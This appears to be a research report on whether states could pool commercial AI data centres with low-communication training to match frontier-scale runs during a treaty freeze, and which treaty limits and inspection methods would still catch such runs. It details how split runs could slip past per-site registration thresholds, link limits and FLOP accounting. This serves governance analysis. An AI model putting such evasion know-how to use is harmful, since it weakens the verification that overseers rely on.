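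Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that its site database covered 45% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 78%. In March the database had covered only 26%, leaving about 15 million H100-equivalents at sites outside it. The ten-site pool would be 2% of that uncovered capacity.

Epoch AI's database has its weakest coverage of sites the size a pool might use. It generally includes a site only if the site will eventually have about 100 megawatts for computing, with a lower threshold outside the United States. A site with 30,000 H100-equivalents needs about 25 megawatts if its chips are as efficient as those at Colossus 2, or about 54 megawatts if they are like those at Ulanqab. The database also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024.

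The totals show that the chips in many countries, or at least in the United States and China, could supply a pool of 300,000 H100-equivalents several times over, but they don't show how many sites are suitable. If most of the missing chips are in a few hundred medium-sized sites, pooling ten of those sites would be fairly simple. If they are in thousands of server rooms with a few hundred chips each, the extra-compute factor would be much higher, and many sites would be too small to train a replica of a large model.

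### Reinforcement learning on inference chips

All these estimates are for pretraining. Epoch AI expects developers to use much of their future computing power for reinforcement learning and for generating training text, both of which are easier to spread over many sites. In reinforcement learning, most of the machines run inference, which means they use a finished copy of the model to produce text, as they would for a customer.

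Inference puts different demands on a chip from pretraining. A model produces text one token at a time, and for every token the chip has to read all the parameters in use from its memory and perform about 2 FLOP with each. For a model with 50 billion parameters at 8 bits each, running on one H100, reading the parameters takes about 15 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds. The chip can use each reading for many texts at once, but it also has to store and reread intermediate results for every text, so memory often remains the bottleneck.

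In reinforcement learning, generating attempts takes more chip time than the backward pass that learns from them, even though the backward pass needs twice as much arithmetic, according to Epoch AI. A chip with fast memory can be very useful for generating attempts even if it is slow at arithmetic. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with American export rules, has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for inference. Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. They would match about that many H100s in pretraining, but could match several times more in reinforcement learning.

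The links can be slower too, because machines that generate attempts don't exchange gradients. At 8 bits per parameter, a copy of a trillion-parameter model reaches a site in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit line, and the site can then distribute it internally. Even a site that generated 10 million tokens per second would need only 320 megabits per second to send them back, at 32 bits per token. If a site drops out, the run loses some attempts but continues.

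The machines that update the model can all stay at one site, so the extra-compute factor doesn't apply. With the same four-to-one split as in INTELLECT-2, a pool of 300,000 H100-equivalents would need 60,000 at one site to update the model, and the other 240,000 could generate attempts at any number of sites. Attempts from sites with an older copy of the model might be slightly less useful, but this is a much smaller handicap than pretraining at ten sites.

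Companies are also building large inference sites. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to serve its users, and that it has no current plans to train on them. Chips like these could generate the task attempts used in reinforcement learning, with much the same software used to serve customers. The training would still have to start from a pretrained model, so a state without one would have to pretrain one first or use a published model.

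### Frontier-scale after a freeze

A frontier-scale run is one as large as the largest known run at the time. While frontier runs grow fivefold a year, a pool of ten sites that can match them today will manage less than 1% of the frontier scale after three years, unless the pool grows too. If an agreement froze training, the frontier would stop growing, and the same ten sites would remain as capable of matching it as they were when the freeze began.

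The number of sites needed depends heavily on when the freeze begins. If it had begun with Grok 4 in July 2025, nine sites of 30,000 H100-equivalents could match the frontier in 100 days. If it began in November 2026 at $4.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, where the earlier growth rate would have put the frontier, matching it in 100 days would take about 120 such sites, or ten sites of about 230,000. With no rivals releasing better models, a state could also reasonably train for a year, in which time ten sites of 30,000 could reach $2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP.

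Chips might keep improving during the freeze, since companies would still want them to run existing models. According to Epoch AI, the record size for a single site grew 3.3-fold a year from August 2024 to mid-2026. Three more years at that rate would make the largest site 36 times as large. A ban on larger training runs would presumably slow investment, but even a single ordinary site might eventually be large enough to repeat the frontier run from before the freeze.

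Better training methods would have a similar effect. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers halved the compute needed for a given quality each year. After three years, a model as good as Grok 4 would take about $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which one site of 30,000 H100-equivalents could do in 70 days. A model as good as the best from November 2026 would take about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which is within reach of the ten-site pool. After a long freeze, a run could therefore produce a frontier-quality model with far less compute than the largest runs before the freeze.

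## What would a state need besides the chips?

The chips in these clusters would belong to private companies and already be in use by customers. To train a model on them, a state would need the legal power to use them and a way of dealing with the customers it displaced. It would also need engineers, working software, training data at each site, and protection for the model. Low-communication methods solve a networking problem, but they help with some of these other needs more than others.

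### American law

The main American statute is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Under Title I, the President can require firms to accept government contracts and perform them ahead of all others. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he considers necessary for national defence, in the words of the US Code.

Agencies regularly use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to have suppliers fill their orders first, including orders for software and IT services. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, considers that power well established but describes forced contracts and allocation as largely untested. The government has barely used the allocation power except to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

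An order for computing time would probably be the easiest to defend in court. A cloud company already rents out its chips, so the government would be asking for an ordinary service, only sooner. Regulations let a firm refuse an order for a service it doesn't perform, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A developer that uses its clusters only for its own models could try to refuse on that ground.

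Ordering a company to train a particular model would be harder. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein argued that forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would look like a demand for a new product, which the DPA doesn't clearly authorise. Three days after the threat, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools (Business Today, *Trump vs Anthropic*, 2026), leaving open whether the DPA authorises such an order.

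The Act's priority power expressly excludes contracts of employment, so the government has a stronger claim to machines than to the people who know how to train models on them.

It is also unclear whether Title I is still in force. Most of the DPA was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* does not list the Act among the authorities extended by that month's stopgap funding law. Congress revived the Act after an earlier lapse in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would renew the Act for five years but restrict Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. As introduced in the US House of Representatives (2026), the bill would also limit government control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, plus a possible 180 days, which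 is more than enough time for a 100-day training run.

Other powers are narrower. Congress let the DPA's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A separate statute, the US Code's *Industrial mobilization*, lets the President order goods from firms during war or when war is imminent, and provides for taking over manufacturing plants. A court might not count a data centre as a manufacturing plant.

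The government could also ask companies to cooperate. The DPA's section on voluntary agreements protects competing firms from antitrust claims when they coordinate, and it is one of the few sections that never expire (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Trump called for such agreements in June 2026 to speed up weapons deliveries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026).

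### Chinese law

China's revised National Defense Mobilization Law took effect on 1 October 2026. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) reports that the law covers threats to "development interests" as well as to sovereignty and territory, and lets the state requisition or expropriate civilian resources with compensation. The 2010 version mentioned only requisition. Expropriation implies broader control over firms and their assets, and a Taiwanese security specialist quoted in Domino Theory's *New law prepares Chinese society for wartime crisis* thinks it could apply to foreign companies in China too.

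Once the state declares mobilisation, it can requisition almost any facilities, equipment or premises, according to Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026). This presumably includes private data centres. Datenna's list of the sectors to which the law gives special defence duties includes telecommunications and cybersecurity but not computing centres. Datenna sells background checks on Chinese firms, so it has an interest in stressing the risk.

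Article 9 of the National People's Congress' April draft revision of China's National Defence Mobilisation Law, *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), would require organisations to prepare in peacetime and to carry out assigned tasks after mobilisation begins. Hoffman, in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, found that the draft extends stockpiling and priority-supply duties to cover data and software. A state that could assign tasks to an AI developer would be able to use the developer's engineers as well as its chips.

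Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party, so a lawsuit is unlikely to stop a requisition. The procedure is less certain, because officials still have to write supporting regulations and no public case shows how they would take over a working AI cluster. Under the 2010 law, the legislature's standing committee had to decide on mobilisation before the president could begin it (Library of Congress, 2010).

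Low-communication training gives a state more choice of clusters, because the sites need not be close together or share special fibre. A government could leave out a company that was likely to sue and use willing owners elsewhere. The method adds no legal power in either country.

### Displaced customers

A pool of 300,000 H100-equivalents would provide 720 million chip-hours in 100 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, other customers would lose access to about $1.4 billion worth of computing. If those customers run products on the chips and cannot rent capacity elsewhere, the rent is a small part of the harm.

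American law is fairly clear about the broken contracts, at least while Title I of the Defense Production Act is in force. According to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a government order with a priority rating takes precedence over unrated commercial work. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 11.6* sets two levels of rating, DO and the higher DX, which would matter if other defence users had already booked the same chips. The Act also shields firms from damages when obeying an order makes them miss other deliveries, so the displaced customer bears the loss.

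The National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) provides for "fair and reasonable" compensation for direct economic losses from requisition. A data centre's lost rent would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether a customer could claim for business it lost because its rented cluster was requisitioned.

Training across sites spreads this disruption but increases the total. With an extra-compute factor of 1.6, the ten-site pool displaces users from about 110,000 more chips than a single-site run would. But the state doesn't have to take all of any site, so the owners can move some customers to the remaining chips. If it accepted a longer run, the state could also use chips only at quiet times of day, as Google simulated with part-time learners.

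A treaty might reduce competition for chips. Developers who had to stop large training runs would have spare clusters, though they would probably soon use them to serve existing models.

### Software and staff

Getting a large model to train efficiently on an unfamiliar cluster can take a lot of work. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes tests on JUPITER, a public supercomputer at Jülich in Germany. A consortium of the company Domyn and two Fraunhofer institutes wanted to train a mixture-of-experts model that has 952 billion parameters and uses 32.8 billion of them for each token. The engineers raised the training speed from 90 to about 1,300 tokens per second per chip, with one replica of the model spread across 384 chips.

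The engineers went from using under 2% of the chips' 16-bit peak to about a quarter of it, as calculated with the $6ND$ formula. The formula leaves out some of the arithmetic needed for very long passages of text, so the true figures are somewhat higher. The chips were from the same Nvidia generation as the H100. The difficulty came from the machine around them, which was built for general scientific research. Links between machines were 36 times slower than the link between a chip and its own processor, and the processors had a quarter of the memory this type of hardware supports. Among other changes, the engineers removed most of the optimiser's communication and moved intermediate results to the processors' memory.

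At the starting speed, a pool of 300,000 chips would do only as much work as about 21,000 chips at the final speed. That loss is far greater than the penalty for splitting a run across ten sites. This is a pessimistic case, since commercial AI clusters are better suited to this work and their operators may already have efficient software. But a state that took over ten clusters from ten owners could face different problems at each one.

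With low-communication methods, each site can keep software written for its own chips as long as every site trains the same model. A central team would mainly have to write and test the software that merges the results.

Experienced staff are harder to spread across sites. A small team could choose the settings and monitor the whole run from one place, and with Decoupled DiLoCo a breakdown at one site wouldn't stop the others. But someone at each site would still have to find out why a chip had failed or a replica had slowed down. The DPA lets the government call up a volunteer pool of industry executives, but executives don't usually do this kind of troubleshooting.

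Governments also need people who can manage the contracts. Nadia Schadlow, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says that the Pentagon's Defense Production Act offices are often understaffed and lack the expertise to judge many projects, and that other agencies have similar problems.

### Training data and model weights

Moving text to the sites is the easiest requirement to meet. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens take up about 59 terabytes at 32 bits each. In a ten-site run, each site needs a tenth of that, which takes about 80 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit line. Images and video would take much longer, but the organiser could send them in instalments during the run.

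Getting good data could be harder than moving it. Developers put a lot of work into collecting and filtering text, and a state without their help would have to repeat that work or use a public collection. Low-communication training has one advantage here, because sites can train on data that never leaves them. Kryś and colleagues suggest that this could allow training on private conversations, car telemetry and security-camera recordings that their owners are unwilling to share with AI developers.

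Security gets worse as sites are added. Each DiLoCo site holds a full copy of the model's parameters, which developers also call its weights. For a trillion parameters at 16 bits each, the copy is 2 terabytes, which fits on a single disk. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each site had a 2% chance of losing its copy during the run. With ten independent sites, the chance that at least one did so would be

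$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

Staff at commercial sites may lack security clearance, and other customers may use the same building. Any of the ten sites could also send back harmful updates, so the organiser would need checks like those in the Covenant-72B run. If the model were split between sites, no site would hold all of it, but training would require much more bandwidth.

How much this matters depends on the state's purpose. AI companies already copy their models to many data centres to serve customers, so a state might accept the same risk. A government training a secret military model probably would not, and might prefer fewer sites even if that meant a smaller run.

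### Shared scheduling and joint training

Several governments already have programmes that link computing centres, which can mean either shared scheduling or joint training. Shared scheduling lets users send a whole job to another site that has free chips. In joint training, several sites work on the same model at once. Scheduling needs common accounts, billing and a record of which chips are free. Joint training also needs all the sites to be available together and to exchange updates for months.

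China's national network appears to be mainly for scheduling. A policy called "East Data, West Computing" moves work from the crowded east to western regions with more spare energy. Remina (2026), writing in an official newspaper, reports that Xinjiang is linking its centres into one regional network and connecting it to the national one. The plan includes training eastern developers' models in Xinjiang, but the article doesn't describe combining chips there with chips elsewhere for a single training run.

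These policies also do more to encourage construction than to compel anyone to hand over chips. For instance, *网络安全法完成修改* (Wang and Xing, 2025) reports that China's amended Cybersecurity Law commits the state to promoting computing and training-data infrastructure. The power to requisition private centres comes from the mobilisation law.

In the United States, the National AI Research Resource pilot, which began in 2024, gives researchers time on separate machines that agencies and companies contribute. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argued that the government could go further and use the Defense Production Act to obtain chips for a public cloud. If the government put those chips in one place, it would not need to connect distant sites.

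The trillion-parameter work on JUPITER also took place at a single site. The machine is public and hundreds of projects share it, but the consortium did not combine it with other European supercomputers. Most public examples of joint training over long distances, such as Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 and Google's 12-billion-parameter run, come from companies.

Even so, a scheduling network would give a state a useful start. Officials would know where many of the chips were and who was using them, and could use one system to remove customers from several sites. Low-communication software could then link those sites without new fibre. Richter and Rosen describe other information systems that China has built, and is still building, to track resources it could mobilise.

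### How quickly could a state organise the run?

A country with a large commercial AI industry arguably already has most of what it needs. An AI cluster would do much the same work for the state as for its owner, whereas a car factory has to retool before it can make tanks. The chips already have power, cooling and staff. In the United States, five companies own most of the chips, and each has many sites and its own long-distance network. If one of these companies cooperated, the state would get a common set of software and people who knew how to use it.

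Companies may also cooperate without a formal order. By the time of the Anthropic dispute, other leading AI developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. *China's National Defense Mobilization System* (Thorne, 2024) describes a system that coordinates economic development with expected wartime needs. Hoffman concludes that Chinese law treats even commercial models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 as assets the state can mobilise.

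Others think organisation is the slow part. The Chinese defence think tank Dong Fang Hong, quoted by Domino Theory, argues that resources are only "potential" until the state can quickly identify, organise and legally allocate them. The same article gives drones as an example. China has about 70% of the world's drone production capacity, yet researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that the industry could meet only 60% of the country's wartime needs, mostly because civilian firms are hard to mobilise. The comparison with computing is imperfect, since drone makers would have to supply the military with large numbers of new products.

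The evidence from computing is more direct. JUPITER's engineers had to speed up their software 14-fold on a single machine, and the public programmes described above share computers without combining them for a single run. Hoffman also cites Chinese commentators who doubt that the state can keep civilian resources mobilised without causing wider economic harm.

A state working through one or two large cloud companies could probably start within weeks or a few months, because those firms already have most of the organisation it needs. A pool of thirty clusters from thirty owners, with different chips and customers, could easily take a year to run well. No government has publicly tried either, so these times are guesses.

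A state could also do much of the organising in advance by testing the merging software on small models and agreeing terms with owners. During a freeze on frontier training, even a year of preparation would put it at little disadvantage.

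## Which treaty limits would still bind a run spread across sites?

No treaty in force appears to limit AI training, but researchers have drafted several that would. One of the most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from developing AI far more capable than humans. Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will for it. The draft is still a good test case because it combines the main kinds of limit: a cap on the size of training runs, registration of clusters, limits on links, checks on how declared sites use their chips, and controls on chip production.

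The draft bans training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any set of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s must be in a declared site that inspectors can monitor. These limits are far below frontier scale. DeepSeek-V3 took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the proposed maximum.

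### Caps on total FLOP

Existing laws also use compute thresholds, but they impose duties on developers instead of banning runs, so they would not stop a pooled run of any size. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses a systemic risk, so its developer has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ and requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents.

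Treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than laws do, according to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) is an exception. In its example, the American government tells companies not to begin any run above $10^{27}$ FLOP. The table compares these thresholds with the $9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP that ten sites of 30,000 H100-equivalents could perform in 100 days:

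| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Effect above the threshold | Ten-site run compared with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, monitoring | $10^{22}$ | Inspectors must approve the run | 90,000× |
| Draft treaty, ban | $10^{24}$ | Run prohibited | 900× |
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | Duties on the developer | 90× |
| California's SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | Duties on the developer | 9× |
| Aguirre's example | $10^{27}$ | Run prohibited | 0.9× |

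A cap on total FLOP counts arithmetic wherever it takes place, so spreading a run over several sites doesn't help a developer stay under it. The cap is slightly stricter for such a run, because the extra compute needed to make up for splitting also counts. If a split run needs 1.6 times the compute, a ten-site run that stopped at $10^{24}$ FLOP in total would produce a model only as good as one from a single-site run of about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Scher and colleagues also count an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so lower precision wouldn't reduce the total.

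The hard part is measuring the total, since some of the arithmetic behind a model may have taken place at sites the inspectors know nothing about. How much this matters depends on where the cap is. These are the times that sites of 30,000 H100-equivalents would need to reach each level, under the same assumptions as before:

| Total FLOP | One site | Ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ | 16 minutes | 95 seconds |
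| $10^{24}$ | 26 hours | 2.6 hours |
| $10^{25}$ | 11 days | 26 hours |
| $10^{26}$ | 110 days | 11 days |
| $10^{27}$ | 3 years | 110 days |

With a cap of $10^{24}$, a single commercial site could break the rule in about a day, so inspectors would have to watch every such site closely whether or not it worked with others. With a cap of $10^{27}$, one site would need three years to break the rule, but ten sites together would need less than four months. Inspectors who checked each site separately might conclude that none was a threat. Enforcement therefore depends more on adding up compute across sites as the cap rises.

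A treaty also has to define which computation counts. In reinforcement learning, most of the chips may be used only to generate attempts at tasks. If the generating machines use four times as much compute as those that update the model, as in INTELLECT-2, a rule that counted only the updates would miss 80% of the total. Scher and colleagues include reinforcement learning in their definition of a training run but don't spell out how to count the attempts. *Keep the Future Human* is more explicit. It includes the compute used to prepare fine-tuning data and, if a model learns from a larger model's output, the compute used to train the larger model.

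*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures reported by developers. None of the three has an independent technical means of checking those figures.

### Registration of clusters

A site with 30,000 H100-equivalents is almost 1,900 times as large as the biggest cluster that Scher and colleagues would exempt from registration. Each site in a commercial pool would therefore have to register, whether it trained alone or with others. Governments would list the location, type and number of the chips and the links between them, update the list every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

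The draft also treats separate groups of chips as one cluster if their links carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". By this definition, ten pooled sites are a single cluster of 300,000 H100-equivalents. But to apply it, inspectors have to find out that the sites are working together, which they can't learn from a list of chips and addresses.

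The American reporting rule in President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 was much looser. It covered clusters that could perform more than $10^{20}$ operations per second and had links faster than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A site with 30,000 H100s peaks at about $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, or $6 \times 10^{19}$ with 8-bit numbers. Ten such sites could together perform several times the threshold without any one of them reaching it. A rule that applies to each cluster separately needs a low threshold to cover the sites in a pooled run.

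Timing could be a problem even with a low threshold. Scher and colleagues give governments 120 days from the treaty's start to submit their registers, longer than the 100-day run in the example. The training ban would apply from the beginning, but inspectors wouldn't yet have a full list of places to check. The draft's commentary describes a staged alternative, in which sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents come under the rules within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 within another 30. Sites with 30,000 would then be on the list by day 40, but Scher and colleagues worry that stages would give governments more opportunity to hide chips.

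### Visible sites, uncertain runs

Joining a shared run doesn't make a commercial site harder to find, because its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines stay the same. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The sites in the example would each draw roughly 25 to 54 megawatts. Scher and colleagues similarly judge that finding 100,000 chips in one place is easy, finding 10,000 is probably fairly easy, finding 1,000 is uncertain, and finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

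Concentrated ownership also makes distributed runs easier to track. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* cites two computing policy researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who say that only around a dozen companies own enough computing power for a frontier model, even counting all their locations. Epoch AI likewise considers frontier computing easy to track as long as it stays in large data centres, including many separate ones linked by dedicated fibre.

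What no longer works is estimating the largest possible run from the size of the largest site. Let $n_i$ be the number of H100-equivalents at site $i$, $p$ the peak speed of each, $u$ the utilisation and $T$ the length of the run. If every run has to fit into one site, its total FLOP can't exceed

$$C_{\text{one site}} = p\,u\,T \times \max_i n_i$$

If the sites can work together, the limit is

$$C_{\text{pooled}} = p\,u\,T \times \sum_i n_i$$

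For ten equal sites, the second figure is ten times the first. Inspectors can lower it by finding out what the chips were doing. If they confirm that four of the ten sites served customers throughout the period, only the other six belong in the sum. Inspectors can use satellite images and registers to decide where to look, but they need evidence of how the chips were used to estimate how large a run might have been.

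The absence of new fibre is now poor evidence that sites are training separately. Heim and Pilz expected that anyone joining many smaller sites would have to lay a great deal of fibre, which would be easy to notice. This is true of data parallelism for very large models, but Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions with 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which data centres can get from existing connections.

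### Clusters too small to register

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, a training threshold works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and the models people can train below the threshold are not dangerous. Low-communication training threatens the first condition. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) finds that limiting cluster size is not enough by itself to enforce a limit on training.

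Very small clusters are a poor substitute for commercial sites in a frontier-scale run. A pool of 300,000 H100-equivalents would need 18,750 clusters at the draft's registration limit, each with its own power, staff and connection. Epoch AI's rough formula for the splitting penalty gives a factor of 6 at 10,000 sites, so a run across 18,750 would lose well over four fifths of the work. Runs just above a low cap are a greater concern because they need far fewer chips.

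The second condition gets harder to meet as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after three years a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP could match a model that used to take $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. They therefore propose banning research into more efficient training and into distributed methods that could work outside monitored sites. Such a ban might slow further progress, but DiLoCo and several of its successors are already public, some with working software.

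*The Closing Window* lists other responses. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, which the draft treaty already does, or lower the size at which registration begins. Lowering that size would mean inspecting many more owners, including people and companies with no interest in large models. Internet providers could look for unusual data transfers, though according to the paper a capable adversary might defeat this. The paper also suggests giving the task to intelligence agencies. As the relevant cluster size shrinks, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden clusters to fail before other parts of enforcement, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check.

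### Limits on links

Five of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would limit the connections between chips so that a site could serve existing models but not train new ones. These limits can apply inside a site or between sites, and low-communication training affects the two cases differently.

A limit of 100 gigabits per second on traffic between sites would stop data parallelism in the ten-site pool but would not affect low-communication training. With batches of 63 million tokens, the traffic formula gives about 4.4 terabits per second at each site for data parallelism at 16 bits per number, but only 11 gigabits per second for exchanging 4-bit numbers every 100 steps.

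The formula can also be turned round to give the largest run that a link of speed $L$ allows. With $B$ tokens in a batch, $H$ steps between exchanges and $b$ bits per parameter,

$$C = \frac{6\,B\,H\,L\,T}{b}$$

If traffic between sites were limited to 1 gigabit per second, the pool could perform about $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 100 days. That is less than a tenth of what its chips could otherwise do, so the limit would seriously hinder a frontier-scale run, but it is still 80 times the cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP. The limit would have to be about 12 megabits per second, slower than many home connections, to keep the pool's combined run under the cap. Even then, a single site could reach the cap in 26 hours without exchanging anything with the others.

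Serving text needs so little bandwidth that even a large site could do it under a limit $L$ of 1 gigabit per second, but the limit would hurt customers who work with video or large files. Its effect on training also depends on the other terms in the formula, so if researchers found a way to double $H$ without harming the model, a treaty would have to halve $L$ to keep the same effect.

Limits inside a site are more promising. Between exchanges, each DiLoCo site trains its replica with ordinary methods that need very fast links among the chips. Scher and colleagues point out that chips joined by slow cables can run models but can't train large ones efficiently with current methods. Ansari describes a proposal to let chips communicate at full speed only within an approved group, or pod, and at less than 1 gigabyte per second outside it.

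How well this worked would depend on the size of the pod. Serving a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter takes at least 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus some memory for users' text. Training a full replica of the same model takes at least about 150. A pod of a few dozen chips could therefore serve the model but couldn't hold a replica for training. The gap is smaller for chips with more memory, and the pod could hold training replicas of smaller models. Methods that divide a model between groups of chips and compress the traffic between them would narrow the gap further.

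These calculations are rough, and Ansari knows of no published analysis of which limits would prevent frontier training while allowing other demanding scientific work. He considers restrictions built into chips speculative and restrictions on outside equipment possible in the near term. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could focus more on the networking equipment inside machines and the speed of chip memory.

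All these limits are weakest against reinforcement learning. A site that only generates attempts at training tasks needs the same network links as one that serves customers. It also has to receive new copies of the model, but a trillion-parameter copy at 8 bits per parameter takes only about two hours to arrive, even at 1 gigabit per second. A rule that allows a site to serve models therefore allows this work too.

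### Checks on how declared sites use their chips

A DiLoCo site trains in the ordinary way between exchanges, so an inspector there could recognise the training without knowing about the other nine sites. A site of 30,000 H100-equivalents could pass $10^{22}$ FLOP in 16 minutes, so almost any serious training job on it would need approval under the draft treaty. An inspector who found such a job without approval would have grounds to stop it without first working out the size of the whole run. For pretraining on commercial clusters, a low threshold with checks at every site is therefore a much stronger limit than a high cap on total FLOP.

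Scher and colleagues propose stationing inspectors at declared sites and installing tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors would rerun some of the declared work to check that the results matched. If the inspectors couldn't be confident, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard switching off as the dependable last resort, because someone can cut the power to a whole site from one place.

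If one site in a pooled run stopped, the others could carry on, so inspectors would need access to all of them. Kryś and colleagues describe a harder case, a network of volunteers with no central coordinator to receive an order to stop. Commercial sites have known operators and electricity suppliers, so the authorities can find someone responsible.

Software could help inspectors choose which jobs to examine. Ansari reports that programs trained on records from a supercomputer identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signals such as power consumption and memory traffic. At that accuracy, the software would mislabel 50 of every 1,000 jobs, so it is useful for screening but can't prove a violation. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to mislead it, and it becomes less accurate when several providers share a run.

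Approved training is harder to check than unapproved training. If two sites each have permission for a run just below the cap, inspectors need to know whether the sites are training two models or one. With proof of training, a developer regularly saves the model's parameters and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each saved copy. Inspectors can later repeat parts of the run to check the record. In the original DiLoCo, every site starts each round from the same parameters, so identical fingerprints at two sites would be strong evidence of a joint run. In newer versions, the sites' copies are never quite identical, so inspectors would have to compare the parameters directly. Ansari rates proof of training as still needing research, and secure, efficient versions don't yet exist for large runs.

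In reinforcement learning, inspectors at a site that generates attempts would see a model producing text, and would have to find out where the text went. But at least one site has to update the model, and inspectors could recognise that as training. In the example of 300,000 H100-equivalents with a four-to-one split, 60,000 would update the model, quite possibly at one large site. Inspectors could enforce a ban there even if they learned nothing from the other sites. Erdil, quoted by Transformer, cautions that researchers understand reinforcement learning less well than pretraining.

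### Caps on chips

A limit on the number of chips constrains a training run however the chips are connected. Kryś and colleagues write that low-communication training changes how developers can use computing power but doesn't reduce the amount they need. A split run needs more of it, so a shortage of chips hinders it slightly more than a single-site run. This is why Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to stay relevant.

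The draft treaty would track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared site and stop production at any factory where this wasn't possible. The United States and China could also agree on a maximum number of new chips each year, enough to replace old ones and expand modestly. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examine include tracking, but only two include production limits.

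Tracking is feasible because so few companies can make the parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. China is building its own supply chain, so this advantage may not last. Ansari's chart shows it eroding between about 2032 and 2036.

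Limits on new chips do little about chips that companies already own. The ten-site pool would use less than 2% of the world's AI chips, and roughly a sixth to a quarter of China's, depending on the estimate. A cap low enough to rule out such a pool would require both countries to destroy or switch off most of their AI chips. Scher and colleagues considered having countries destroy their existing chips, which would give the others much more warning if one broke the treaty. They decided the benefit didn't clearly outweigh the drawbacks, because they think inspectors can track chips and verify their use.

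The records of existing chips also have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. The untraced total is 15 times the size of the ten-site pool. Most of those chips are probably in ordinary commercial use, but a registry would have to find them before a cap on national totals could have much effect.

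### How ready the checks are

Ansari rates each measure by its most advanced public version. The middle column of the table gives his ratings, and the last column applies each measure to a run across several sites:

| Measure | Readiness | What it could tell inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage records | Usable now | How many chip-hours a customer used at one company |
| Visits to sites | Usable now | Which chips are present and what they are running |
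| Software that classifies jobs | Usable now with cooperative operators, later with others | Whether a job looks like training |
| Chip registry | Near term | Who holds each chip and where it should be |
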